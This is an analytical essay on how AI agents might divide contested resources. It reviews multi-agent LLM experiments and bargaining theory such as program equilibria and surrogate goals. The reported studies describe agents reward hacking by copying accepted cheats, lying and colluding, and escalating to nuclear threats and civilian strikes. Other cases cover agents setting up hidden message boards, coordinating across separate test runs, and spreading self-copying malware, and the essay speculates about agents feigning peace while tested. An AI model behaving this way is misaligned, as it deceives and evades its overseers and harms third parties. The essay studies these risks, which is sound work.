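Animals settle many disputes without contracts. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and a resident challenges any male that enters his patch. In 1978 the biologist Nick Davies reported that the two spiral upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder leaves. When Davies removed a resident and let another male settle, the new resident won when the old one returned, even if the new resident had held the patch only briefly. When Davies tricked two males into treating the same patch as their own, their contests lasted about ten times as long.

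These results seemed to show the possessor convention, since the same male could win as a resident and lose as an intruder, but later researchers doubted this explanation. Stutt and Willmer suggested in 1998 that residents win because sunlight warms their flight muscles. Kemp and Wiklund argued in 2004 that the more aggressive males end up as residents. In 2010 Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund let some males spend half an hour with a female. These males were then more likely to win a contest for a patch, perhaps because they had a stronger reason to persist.

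If resident butterflies win because they are warmer or more motivated, their wins suggest that possession often comes with real advantages, which makes it more like the defender's advantage in distant galaxies. The wins would then not be evidence that an arbitrary rule can protect property by itself. The long contests between two apparent residents do fit the model's prediction for rivals who each see themselves as the possessor.

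### Territory that nobody owns

States also deal with each other without an enforcer, and four agreements cover places that no state fully controls.

| Agreement | What it divided | What it left undivided |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Nothing, but it froze existing claims | The whole continent |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nothing, but states keep what they launch | Everything beyond Earth |
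| Moon Agreement (1979) | Nothing, but it required states to share the benefits of resources | The Moon and other bodies in the solar system |
| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | Resources within 200 nautical miles of coasts | The high seas and the deep seabed |

Before the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty neither recognises nor cancels these claims, so rivals could sign without giving theirs up. It also bans military bases and lets the parties inspect each other's stations.

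The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory in space by use, occupation or any other means. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, counts 115 parties to the treaty, including every state able to reach space. The Moon Agreement has only 17 parties, and none of them can launch a spacecraft. The agreement calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and requires states to share the benefits under a new international system. The Law of the Sea Convention gave coastal states exclusive rights near their shores, which most welcomed. It also set up an authority over minerals in the deep seabed, which is one reason the United States has not joined.

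Haqq-Misra infers that spacefaring states will resist any new body with power over them, that some will reject compulsory sharing, and that too few will join new space treaties for the treaties to matter. He calls this a working hypothesis, and it rests on a handful of agreements, mostly from the Cold War. AI agents could have stronger reasons to create an enforcer than states have had.

States also agreed to leave Antarctica and the Moon undivided when hardly anyone could profit from them. On Demsetz's theory, rival claims would appear only once these places became worth defending. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have already authorised companies to extract resources in space, on the view that mining is not a claim to territory. The calm so far may therefore be weak evidence of how well these treaties would survive a race for the solar system.

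The Outer Space Treaty also allows something like a miner's claim. A state cannot own an asteroid, but it still owns any equipment it puts there. If that equipment covered the asteroid, the state would control the asteroid in practice. States are allowed to inspect each other's installations in space, but none has done so. Haqq-Misra doubts that visits to interstellar craft would be feasible.

He expects shared practice to shape the rules more than new treaties do, as it did in much of maritime law. Mining law in California also grew out of practice. An 1851 state law allowed courts to decide disputes by the miners' own customs, and federal laws from 1866 onwards largely confirmed those customs. If space follows this pattern, the first agents to settle there could set much of the law for later arrivals.

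### What would be different for AI agents

Miners could vote instead of fighting because guns made most of them roughly equal in strength. AI agents may be far less equal. If one has ten times the computing capacity of the others combined, it has no reason to accept the result of a vote it would lose. Even if the agents start out equal, they could gain votes and claims by copying themselves. Suppose A, B and C each run 300 copies, and each copy has one vote and may hold one claim. If A doubles its copies, its share of the votes and claims rises from a third to a half. To prevent this, the agents would have to base votes and claims on resources rather than on the number of copies.

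Copying would also defeat the requirement to work a claim. A miner could be in only one place, so the requirement stopped him from holding ground for years in the hope of selling it. An AI could leave a copy working at every site it reached. Agents that wanted to prevent hoarding would need a direct limit on how much each could hold, and some way to check that each stayed within it.

Repeated contact helped the people in several of these cases, because someone who cheated might later need a partner. Two AIs in one solar system could also deal with each other constantly, but they would launch their first probes only once. California's gold miners in 1848 could avoid a quarrel by moving upstream, but an agent that reaches other stars too late may find no unclaimed resources left.

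Other differences could make agreement easier for AIs than for miners or butterflies. AIs might be able to show their code to a rival or merge with that rival. They might also be able to make binding offers on their own, whereas offers in the contest experiment were binding only because of its rules.

People's sense of fairness could explain why non-binding payments still reduced fighting in these experiments, and why players turned down binding offers that would have left them better off. An AI that cared only about its share of resources would accept any binding offer worth more to it than fighting, but it would take a non-binding payment and then fight if fighting would gain it more. An AI that had learned to bargain from human examples might behave more like the players.

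## Experiments with AI agents that compete for resources

Today's language models are AI systems that learned from human examples, because developers trained them on enormous amounts of text. A model becomes an agent when someone gives it a task, a set of possible actions and a written description of its situation (the prompt). Researchers have put such agents into simulated wars, famines and fisheries. In a simulation, researchers can run the same conflict many times and change one feature at a time.

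### Attack or hold back

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which agents simultaneously chose each round whether to attack or do nothing. The first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each agent from best to worst: attacking while the other did nothing, peace, a war in which both attacked, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

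In the basic version, two agents played without knowing the number of rounds and could not communicate. The other three versions each changed one thing, either adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them post public messages. Each of four models played 20 games of each version against copies of itself. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war.

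| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known last round | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Knowing which round was last had the largest effect. An agent that attacks in round ten has no later peace to lose, so each agent expects the other to attack then. Restraint in round nine therefore can't secure peace in round ten, and the same reasoning extends back to round one. Agents often worked through this argument in their written reasoning, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. Rival agents in one solar system could face a similar problem before their first launches if both know that neither can stop the other afterwards.

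Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one attacker is enough to start a war. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini fought in 75 per cent of games, which is what would happen if each independently attacked half the time. Three such agents would fight in 87.5 per cent of games. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of about 71 per cent, so this effect accounts for roughly a third of the rise from 65 per cent with two agents to 81.3 per cent with three. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which fought in none of its 20 games with two agents and six of its 20 games with three.

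The messages themselves probably did little to prevent war. The number of games with a first-round war fell from 51 without messaging to 33 with it, but agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second round. Each version had only one war after the first round, so there was little left for the messages to prevent. Perhaps agents that expected to talk were more willing to wait. Some GPT-5 agents used the channel to propose that anyone planning an attack announce it a round in advance, but nothing bound them to do so.

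These games do not show whether agents can divide a stock of resources, because the agents had nothing to divide. They could not offer each other a share, compensate a rival for holding back or make a binding deal. The prompt gave no odds of victory or losses from war, so there was no way to work out a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. It also left unclear whether the agents would receive the reward for peace once or in every round, which largely determines whether restraint makes sense. GPT-5 tended to reason that attacking would avoid the worst outcome, while Sonnet reasoned that attacking would end "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes".

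A closer test of Fearon's argument would give two agents a stock of resources to divide, tell them the odds of winning a fight and the losses it would cause, and let them make offers. Chupilkin suggests some steps toward this, including adding private information, coalitions and institutions that can enforce commitments.

### Threats without concessions

In simulated crises, agents have more options than attack or peace. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues, is one of several war-game studies from around 2024. According to Chupilkin, these studies often found that models were quick to escalate and differed greatly from one another.

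*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises, where moves were scored on a scale that reached 1,000 for an all-out nuclear exchange. Every model made nuclear threats, but fewer used tactical nuclear weapons, and all-out war was rare. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose moves that scored 950 and 725, and random escalation built into the simulation raised both to 1,000.

The models in that study never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. At most, they became less aggressive. This is a bad sign for bargaining, because a side that never concedes will keep fighting even when a deal would serve it better. The study suggests that the models may have learned in training how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

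In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether models keep a war limited once it has started. In 90 simulations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all chose some civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians as the crises went on. The line between soldiers and civilians is one of Goldstein's obvious stopping points, and the models crossed it even though it must appear many times in their training data.

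### Living on scarce energy

In other simulations, agents need a resource to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid based on a classic simulation called Sugarscape. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it dies if it runs out. It can collect energy from the grid, give energy to others, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

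In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so each model probably had only about six trials.

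This test gave the agents little reason to make a deal. An attack carried no penalty, always succeeded and roughly doubled how long the attacker could survive. No agreement could create more energy, and both agents would eventually run out whatever they did. The peaceful models therefore gave up a clear advantage, at least if the goal was to survive longer.

Masumori and Ikegami's results do not fit well with their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and neither did the smaller mini and Haiku models. In longer simulations with more food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared energy often and attacked occasionally, so its behaviour in the two-agent test was partly a response to desperate conditions.

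*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a larger world in which conflict over territory was most common when food was plentiful. Twenty agents began on a 50-by-50 grid, all running on the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They lived for at most 100 steps and could give or take energy, have offspring, and leave written notes that outlasted them. A second AI system read the logs and labelled events such as coalitions and territorial conflicts.

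When food was plentiful, communities averaged 0.23 events labelled as territorial conflict, adjusted for community size. The researchers suggest that well-fed agents had enough resources to defend an area, while hungry ones gained more from cooperation. By contrast, the miners of 1848 moved on when there was plenty of gold elsewhere.

However, the comparison is flawed because the agents with plentiful food could also remember the last 20 steps, while those in the main experiment could see only the current one. A longer memory might help an agent retaliate for earlier actions or keep track of its territory. The researchers also wrote personality traits, including dominance, into the agents' prompts, partly to offset the models' tendency to cooperate. Some of the conflict may come from these traits.

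Agents formed coalitions in every version of TerraLingua. They proposed alliances in messages, gave energy to allies and wrote shared guides to finding food. On average, 41 per cent of the agents in a community read a note written there, compared with 6 per cent of outsiders. Agents also used notes to claim territory or authority. In one run, an agent wrote a note ordering everyone to report to a certain square or face "decisive action". Later notes contained calls for independence, and then a threat against anyone who collaborated without permission. When agents could not read each other's notes, they formed more groups, with looser ties, and shared less. Written records seem to have helped these agents cooperate, as written codes helped the miners. But one agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south so that it could have the area to itself.

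Agents in these worlds could think as long as they liked without using any energy. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent generates uses up some of the resource it needs to survive. This is closer to a contest over computing capacity, where an agent's planning uses some of that capacity. Smaller agents coped with scarcity better than the researchers expected. When the agents competed, some gave others self-serving advice.

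### Sharing a stock that can run out

In some earlier work, agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, harvested a shared resource but had no language to bargain in. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, uses language models, which can discuss the problem. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes its rules. Agents play fishermen who decide each month how much to catch, then talk freely before the next catch. The fish reproduce if enough remain, and the game ends after 12 months or when the stock collapses.

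*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups in GovSim fail to preserve the shared stock. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of overfishing. More capable agents might avoid that mistake, and a star, unlike a fish population, does not grow back. The same paper notes that earlier experiments imposed rules on the agents from outside, even in negotiations where some parties could veto a deal. Its simulation gives one agent the right to take everything that remains, which is closer to a world where no one can enforce rules on the strongest agent.

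Language models have sometimes divided a resource without anyone telling them to. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which agents running competing firms avoided competition by splitting markets between them. Of these results, this is the closest to a peaceful division of resources, but it harms customers, so it is also an example of what Hammond and colleagues call collusion. Many of these markets had only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. Two firms may find a split that three or more would not, since any two of three agents may be able to gain by joining against the third.

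In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) simulated war among twenty agents that shared a resource. The agents all ran on GPT-5 mini, and each had about five neighbours. They started with industry and weapons and could build more of both. Polluting industry and weapons used up a shared biosphere, and every agent lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore it.

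An agent with more weapons than its neighbour could attack and take some of the neighbour's industry. For example, if agent A had 8 units of weapons and agent B had 5, each would lose 5 units, and A could use its remaining 3 to take up to 3 units of B's industry. A deal could have saved both sides' weapons, but B had no way to hand over industry in return for peace.

Agents made nearly three times as many attacks when they could see their neighbours' resources. In Fearon's argument, information helps because it lets rivals agree on a deal. When no deal is possible, it mostly shows an attacker which neighbours are weak. Games also lasted longer when agents had this information, which left more time for attacks. However, more of the biosphere survived, with an average of 22.6 per cent left at the end compared with 3.5 per cent otherwise.

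The researchers then let agents announce whom they planned to attack next. The share of games that ended with the biosphere exhausted fell from 40 to 7 per cent, but the average share of agents still alive at the end also fell, from 65 to 35 per cent. Even when agents did not have permission to lie, 44 per cent of their announcements did not match what they did next, compared with 65 per cent when they had permission.

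In most of these false announcements, an agent made a threat it did not carry out or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 per cent of cases. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but a sincere agent might change its plan if its target bought more weapons or another agent attacked it first, so the true rate of deliberate deceit is probably lower than their count.

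When agents could see how often their neighbours had kept their word, the overall rate of false announcements hardly changed, but the share of games ending in extinction fell from 13 per cent to zero. A record of past behaviour may therefore help agents by letting them decide whom to believe, even if it does not make them honest.

### How rule-breaking spreads

A division of resources among many agents depends on most of them continuing to follow the rules after one has broken them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how rule-breaking spreads, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was wrong, so a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to cheat by writing code just to pass that test, and told them to report a task they could not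 complete.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

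Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and instructed one agent in each network to cheat. No label showed whether work had passed. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent cheated after three rounds.

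Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent if it marked the cheat as accepted. Adding to the record that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat only from 96 to 68 per cent. If agents that share a star system behave similarly, a monitor that wrongly clears one case of overuse could do more harm than one that reports late.

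But these cheats differ from treaty violations. They took nothing from other agents, so the others had no reason to retaliate. They also showed other agents how to pass a test that honest work could not pass, and agents may have copied the method without taking the cheating as permission to break the rule. The spread also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem.

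The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also varied by model. It increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not resist bad examples in the same way. In another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

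### Agents at work

Companies already give AI agents real computers, so disputes between agents could happen outside experiments. But the best-known incidents so far involve agents that worked together. Anderson reviews three of them in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In one, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. In another, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate. In the third, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different Claude agents.

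None of the sources discussed here documents a dispute between agents over computing capacity or money, though such disputes may have gone unnoticed or unreported. These incidents show agents cooperating against the wishes of outsiders. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing it, much as Vaid's agents followed their teammates. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for that test and used models with weaker safeguards, so the incident gives little idea of how often ordinary agents would do this.

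The experiment closest to a real dispute appears in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in actual use, and ran three copies of the same Claude model at a time. Each copy had to translate one shared program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents tried to stop each other. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade press account, they interpreted changes that disrupted their work as deliberate obstruction and disabled each other's accounts. Anderson adds that some escalated to malware that copied itself.

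The agents could have avoided this fight by drawing lots for the language, or by stopping to ask the people who had given them the tasks. Their goals conflicted even though they were copies of one model, because the goals came from their instructions. Two agents built by the same company could therefore fight over resources if their owners want different things.

Training can also make agents more ruthless. In Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in this test after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the combination of this training and some training for business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8. Training an agent to resist exploitation may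 therefore also make it harder to make deals with.

### What depends on the prompt

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how an agent behaves. Masumori and Ikegami repeated their two-agent test with one extra sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50 per cent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. The researchers interpret the fall in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that the model has a real survival instinct, which it sets aside in a game. The fall could equally mean that the model plays whatever role the text suggests, and that it takes a story about a starving agent as a cue for violence.

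Vaid found a similar effect from one sentence explaining that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with no teammate's work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated with this sentence and 4 of 68 without it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt, in a contest between two nations over a fictional resource called oranium. Its full title includes the advice to ask in Japanese. Some models refused to discuss a nuclear strike until the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game.

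Other results hold across models. All four of Chupilkin's models fought more when a third agent was present and always fought when they knew which round was last. Every model in the nuclear crises made threats, and every model that Drinkall tested attacked civilian targets. These patterns are less likely to be quirks of one system. But the models learned from much of the same writing, including game theory textbooks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among agents with separate origins would be. GPT-5 and Gemini both cited "backward induction" as their reason for attacking in games with a known last round.

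An agent with lasting goals would have more at stake than any of these models. A model that wins oranium cannot use it after the game ends, and it tries to win only because the prompt assigns that goal. An agent that wanted to fill galaxies with paperclips would care what happened after the contest and would have a reason to stay alive. Current models are inconsistent about self-preservation. When Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure by crossing a deadly poison zone, GPT-4.1 obeyed in every trial and GPT-4o in a third of them.

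An agent with lasting goals might also recognise a test and behave peacefully until it had something real to gain, so peaceful results would be poor evidence of what it would do later. It would also have options that these experiments leave out, such as showing its code to a rival, merging with that rival or making binding commitments. Some dangers would remain, because they come more from the situation than from the model. One attacker would still be enough to start a war among many agents, and a known last chance to attack would still make restraint harder to sustain.

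The first powerful agents may not have lasting goals. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings and past interactions as well as its underlying model. They cite a simulation in which agents at first treated every gain for a rival as a loss for themselves, then gradually learned to cooperate under a social contract. Anderson warns that this dependence can also be dangerous, because many copies of a model may become harmful together when they meet the same situation. If agents like these come to control large stocks of matter and energy, their instructions and first dealings with each other could affect how they divide those resources as much as their strength does.

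## Safer threats and commitments, in theory and in tests

Game theorists have worked out some of what could happen if agents could read each other's code and make binding promises. Researchers have begun testing a small part of this theory on language models.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B face a prisoner's dilemma in which each decides whether to arm. If both stay unarmed, each gets 2. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each does better by arming, so both arm and get 1.

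Now suppose each agent hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both agents use it, both stay unarmed and get 2. If B switched to a program that always arms, A's program would detect the different code and arm too, so B would get only 1. Neither agent gains by switching. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

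McAfee's program is fragile because it would defect if the other program's code had a single extra space. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, however its code is written.

Reading each other's code helps less when agents want to cooperate but prefer different deals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they name different slots, both get nothing. Suppose A thinks B will probably use a program that names slot 2 unless it reads that A's program always names slot 1, in which case it names slot 1 too. A's best choice is then a program that always names slot 1. But B may reason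 the same way and submit a program that always names slot 2, and then both get nothing.

Transparency makes the rigid program attractive because B's program can read A's code and verify that it contains no alternative to the demand. This rules out the bluffing that is possible when a negotiator calls a demand final. If B's program could not read the code, it would have less reason to give way.

### Making a clash less destructive

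Suppose agents A and B each have an even chance of winning all 100 units in a war, and each would lose 30 units by fighting, so each expects an average of 20 units from war. Before they talk, each must either lock in a demand for 70 or stay flexible, without knowing what the other will do. A flexible agent accepts 30 if the other demands 70, and two flexible agents get 50 each. If both lock in the demand, they fight.

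If each side locks in the demand two thirds of the time, neither can gain by doing it more or less often. Each gets about 37 units on average, and they go to war four times in nine.

A and B could agree beforehand that if their demands clash, they will fight a limited war in which each loses 15 units instead of 30. A clash is then worth 35 units to each. If they keep making demands as before, each agent's average rises to about 43 units.

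But the agreement makes it safer to be stubborn. A clash now leaves each agent with 35, which is better than accepting 30, so each does better by demanding 70 whatever the other does. If both do so, every negotiation ends in a limited war, and each gets less than the 37 it had without the agreement.

The agreement must therefore also have each agent commit to making only the demands it would have made if full war were still the alternative. Each is then as likely as before to win a concession, and a clash does less harm. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced such arrangements in 2022 as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without the change.

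The two agents could both accept a less destructive war without agreeing on what is fair, even if one insists on Nash's rule and the other on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. They also do not have to agree on how the talks would have gone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that if each side expects the other to back down, neither will see a compromise as a gain. In the example, an agent that expects to get 70 would turn down a fixed 50. It has no such reason to turn down a less destructive war, because the change makes no difference if the other side does back down.

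The replacement could be even milder. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests that agents could honour the outcome of a simulated war. If the simulation used up nothing and the loser accepted the result, a clash would be worth 50 to each agent.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask whether agents would adopt such improvements if each had to write its program alone. Each of their renegotiation programs consists of an ordinary bargaining program and a fallback. It first checks whether the other agent's program can also renegotiate. If so, it computes what the two ordinary programs would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what they would have done without renegotiation.

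In an example from DiGiovanni, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share for its values, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs they still make these demands, but each also proposes that if the talks fail, both will try to take over without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, B does not use the device.

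Adding a fallback makes no difference if the talks succeed or if the other side proposes something else, and it helps both sides if the proposals match. But a rival that reads the fallback might bargain harder because failure would do less harm. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that each agent is certain it will not be punished for offering to renegotiate, meaning that a rival that does not end up renegotiating with it responds just as it would have responded to the ordinary program. Under this assumption, an agent always does at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one.

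The agents could still propose different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. To avoid this, each program can propose a set of acceptable outcomes, and the two programs pick one that is in both sets. Each set can depend on the other program, so that an agent offers a modest fallback only where it would not replace a better outcome.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under similar assumptions, each agent can expect at least as much as it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, since moving away from either would leave someone worse off. Each agent gets 1 from the slot it likes less, so each is sure of at least 1 instead of nothing. One way to guarantee this is for both programs to fall back on slot 3.

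The guarantee stops there because a better fallback would give B a new reason to hold out. B can get 1 by accepting slot 1, so a fallback also worth 1 gives it no such reason. But if A offered B a fallback worth 2, B would rather let the talks fail than accept slot 1, and A would lose its chance of getting the slot it likes best.

For agents dividing a stock of resources, this is often a weak guarantee. If every split of the 100 units is possible, A's worst efficient outcome is that B gets everything, so the theorem guarantees A only 0 or more. Even the full war in the earlier example was worth 20. The result helps only when war would leave an agent worse off than surrendering everything in dispute. In an example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, two nations dispute territory worth 100 units, and a war would do 50 units of damage to each.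 The theorem ensures that neither ends up worse off than if it had let the other take the territory. It could therefore keep agents from using doomsday devices, but not from fighting ordinary wars over resources.

The proof also assumes that agents commit independently of each other, read each other's code perfectly, and know what every outcome is worth to everyone. DiGiovanni lists further weaknesses. A rival might ignore the details of a program and bargain harder against any agent that uses safe Pareto improvements. One of the published algorithms offers its fallback too freely, which rivals could exploit, though this looks easy to fix. Agents must also be able to check what a program would have done against a different opponent, which is harder than checking what it does.

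### Surrogate goals

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement changes the target of a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

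Before any threat arrives, Bob can give his agent an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, that makes it care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping $100 worth of hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is as likely to give in as it was to the original threat. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, she loses the same $100 she would have spent on advertisements, but Bob loses nothing.

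Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to oppose the change, but she has no reason to prefer the new threat either. DiGiovanni suggests giving her a small incentive. If the agent responds to the burning of $100 as it would to $101 worth of advertisements, Alice saves a dollar by choosing the harmless threat.

Surrogate goals could matter for the cruel threats that Forethought describes. An agent that cares about animals could come to care equally about a rival wasting some of its own fuel. The rival would keep its bargaining power, but no animals would suffer if the talks failed. Surrogate goals do not stop extortion itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out that the target may still hand over resources, and that a malicious agent may grow stronger by collecting them.

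A threatener might also ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps because it thinks the change is a trick. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that this leaves the target no worse off, because the target still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against that goal as it always did. This argument fails if the target has also committed to resist threats against the original goal more firmly, as some versions of the idea recommend. A threatener that did not understand the arrangement would then be refused more often and carry out more threats against the original goal.

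Private information causes a subtler problem. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener that knows better than its target how much each threat would cost to carry out. Suppose Alice can run the advertisements for $60 because she already owns a website. Burning $100 would then cost her more than the advertisements, so she would threaten Bob's business after all. Bob could tell his agent to respond to a threat to burn $60 as it would to a threat to run the advertisements, but this would give every other rival a cheaper way to threaten him. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles.

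### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They used 101 written scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

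The researchers compared several methods on older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

- **Simple prompt.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on example responses teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers real ones. The researchers did this only with GPT-3.5.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second prompt rewrites it as the matching real threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model that does the rewriting.

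The three-step method keeps any mention of surrogate goals out of the final decision. A model that can identify a threat as harmless might be less likely to give in, which would give the threatener a reason to go back to real threats. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model cannot treat the two kinds of threat differently, because its input does not show which kind it faces.

To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. They then estimated the squared difference between the model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change and its probability of giving in to the real threat before it, so a lower score is better. A model that gave in to rumours 60 per cent of the time and to burning 50 per cent of the time would score 0.01. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5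 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should not affect behaviour when nobody is making a threat. For example, an agent that campaigned against art projects involving burnt banknotes would waste its owner's resources. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat and the model could prevent it. They estimated how much each method changed the model's choices in these scenarios.

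| Method | Typical change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1 to 5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10% |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores held up, and the other methods had little or no effect on these tests. Taking both measures together, the researchers favour the three-step method.

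These results show that a developer can make a model respond to two kinds of threat in nearly the same way. They do not show that a surrogate goal would deflect a real threat, because no threatener took part. The prompt also partly determined how willing the models were to give in. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the prompt to fix both problems.

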